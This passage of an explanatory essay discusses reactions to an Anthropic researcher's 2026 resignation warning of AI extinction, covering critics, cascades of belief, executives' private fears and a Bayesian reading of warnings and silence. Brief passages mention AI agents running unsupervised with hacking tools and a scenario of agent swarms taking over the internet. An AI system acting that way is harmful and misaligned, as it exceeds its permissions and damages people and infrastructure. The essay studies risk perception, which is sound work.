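Some critics attacked Coxon himself. In a post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had in fact been at Anthropic for four months and in the industry for three years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus complained that people were also calling Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks the prediction of extinction is absurd, so he had no reason to protect Coxon. He valued Coxon's posts because they showed what people at the two companies were thinking, which was the subject Coxon was best placed to speak about.

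The better criticism was that Coxon revealed so little. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he wasn't blowing the whistle on anyone because he disclosed nothing the public didn't know. They are right that outsiders can't check a general statement of fear. Forlini also saw an advantage in the vagueness, because the next person to speak may not feel obliged to produce documents if the first didn't.

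Others objected to the beliefs themselves. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by Hubinger's and Marks's replies than by the resignation. He argues that the alarming behavior comes from a narrow class of systems, AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision. He thinks the companies could stop building those with almost no loss, and guesses that they don't because their leaders believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. If they are right, lab employees are repeating the beliefs of their workplace more than reporting anything they discovered there.

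#### Why this warning spread

By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post drew about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes much of the difference to timing. Americans had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, so Coxon had an audience that already disliked the industry. Lichtenberg also describes two kinds of cascade. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. In an information cascade, people stop using their own judgment and copy what others appear to believe. In either case, the number of views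 does not show whether Coxon was right.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people who already hold an opinion hide it until they see that others share it. Their statements then give new information about what they believed all along. Hubinger's and Marks's replies look more like this than like copying, because both men already led safety teams at Anthropic. Most of the millions of people who shared the post had never seen an unreleased model, so their agreement adds almost no evidence about the danger.

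### Whether executives say less than they fear

Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while telling colleagues that they are afraid. If so, the public has been hearing a softened version of their fears. That would also count against the view that the warnings are marketing, since an executive selling fear would have no reason to tone it down.

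Nobody has published recordings of these private conversations, so the claim rests mostly on Coxon's word and on Marks's similar remark about senior staff. Amodei's public language is at least consistent with it. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, while the disaster Amodei described in detail was a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months and doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI improved. The 25% chance he gave Axios was of things going "really, really badly", not of extinction. But a careful person who expected a range of disasters might use the same words.

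Private talk isn't necessarily more honest than public talk. People can misreport their beliefs in whichever direction their listeners prefer. At a company where the respected people are worried, a new employee may sound more frightened over lunch than they are. An executive who sounds calm on television and scared in the office could be adjusting to both audiences.

Exxon scientists' forecasts were also more alarming than what the company's chief executives told the public. The gap that Coxon describes is much narrower, because Amodei has said publicly that the harm from AI might be catastrophic, while Exxon's leaders cast doubt on the harm their scientists forecast.

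### Why "10%" sounds normal inside a laboratory

Hubinger's number had been public for four years. When AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers in 2022 about losing control of advanced AI, their median estimate was 10%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The number caused a panic only when a named person, whose job was to prevent the disaster, said it about his own employer's work.

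Inside AI companies, many people attach percentages to all kinds of beliefs, and a colleague who won't give a number may seem evasive. People also compare their numbers, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% sounds like a moderate in an office where others say 50%. Everyone there has already heard the arguments for building AI anyway, so nobody takes the number to mean that work is about to stop.

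People outside the field are used to percentages that come from counting. If a drug label gives a 10% chance of nausea, about one in ten people in a trial felt sick. A listener who takes Hubinger's figure the same way will think that Anthropic has measured the danger and carried on, when the figure was his personal estimate. But misunderstanding only partly explains the public's reaction. Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year, and it means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Those figures are appalling even to someone who understands that they are guesses.

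Specialists in risk have a different complaint. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A river might have a 1% chance of flooding each year (the hazard), with $10 million of houses beside it (the exposure) that would lose 30% of their value in a flood (the vulnerability). The risk is then $30,000 a year, and the town can reduce it by building a wall, moving the houses or raising them on stilts. Hubinger's 10% combines everything in one number, so readers can't tell from it what the AI would do or at which step people could stop it. Benthall also wonders, with some justification, which outcomes besides extinction Marks meant by "or similarly bad outcomes".

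### What a field's silence tells us

Before 2012, Krueger took his colleagues' lack of concern as evidence that there was little to worry about. People who compare AI with oil and plastics often reason the same way, concluding that plastics pose no extinction risk because chemists don't warn of one. Bayes' rule shows how strong this kind of evidence is.

A field's silence about harm is weak evidence that its product is safe if the field would probably have stayed quiet either way. For example, if a field would stay quiet 90% of the time when its product was seriously harmful and 97% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.90 divided by 0.97, or about 0.93. After hearing nothing, someone who was 2% confident in the harm should drop to about 1.9%, and someone who started at 50% should drop to 48%.

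If one norm keeps thousands of engineers quiet, their silence may be little more evidence of safety than a single engineer's silence. Thirty independent silences of this kind would cut the odds of danger to about a tenth of what they were, but colleagues' silences are no more independent than their warnings.

The table shows how the same 2% would change in three invented fields.

| Type of field | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | 2% becomes, after a warning | 2% becomes, after silence |
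|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reticent | 10% | 3% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Candid | 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Alarmed | 90% | 60% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

In a reticent field, members keep their worries about risks private, as the vinyl chloride companies did and as Exxon's leaders did on the climate. Public calm in the oil and plastics industries is therefore poor evidence that their products are harmless. The case that neither oil nor plastics will cause human extinction is much stronger because it rests on other evidence, including private documents and the lack of a plausible way for either to kill everyone.

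### Whether AI warnings now count for less

If Krueger remembers correctly, AI was a reticent field in 2010, and a researcher who warned of extinction risked looking foolish. Parts of the field now resemble the alarmed field in the table. An Anthropic employee who says that AI might kill everyone is agreeing with their managers, and would probably say so in many situations where the danger was small. With the table's invented numbers, a warning that would once have raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 2% to 6.4% now raises it only to 3%.

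Reassurance from AI safety researchers has become more informative because it goes against their field's norms. If most of Anthropic's safety staff announced that they had stopped worrying, they would be contradicting their colleagues and their own past statements, and weakening the case for their own budgets. Outsiders should take such an announcement far more seriously than a reassuring press release from a plastics company.

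But the discount doesn't apply to warnings that people gave when the norm discouraged them, such as Amodei's in 2013. Norms can also change in response to evidence. Several people who signed the July petition said that the speed of recent progress had shocked them, and the attack on Hugging Face was a real event. If evidence of danger made the subject respectable, outsiders should still count that evidence, but they shouldn't count it again for each person who speaks up because of it.

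In anonymous surveys, the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, before most of them would have discussed it in public. The median was still 5% in 2023, after hundreds of researchers had signed the statement on extinction. Over those years, the field's norms seem to have changed what researchers said much more than what they thought. The surveys don't cover the summer of 2026, when beliefs may well have changed too.

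Norms also differ between employers. Hubinger could say "10%" and keep his job at Anthropic. An engineer at Nvidia, whose chief executive says he has never worried about AI, would take a bigger risk by saying the same thing, so the statement would be better evidence of what the engineer believes.
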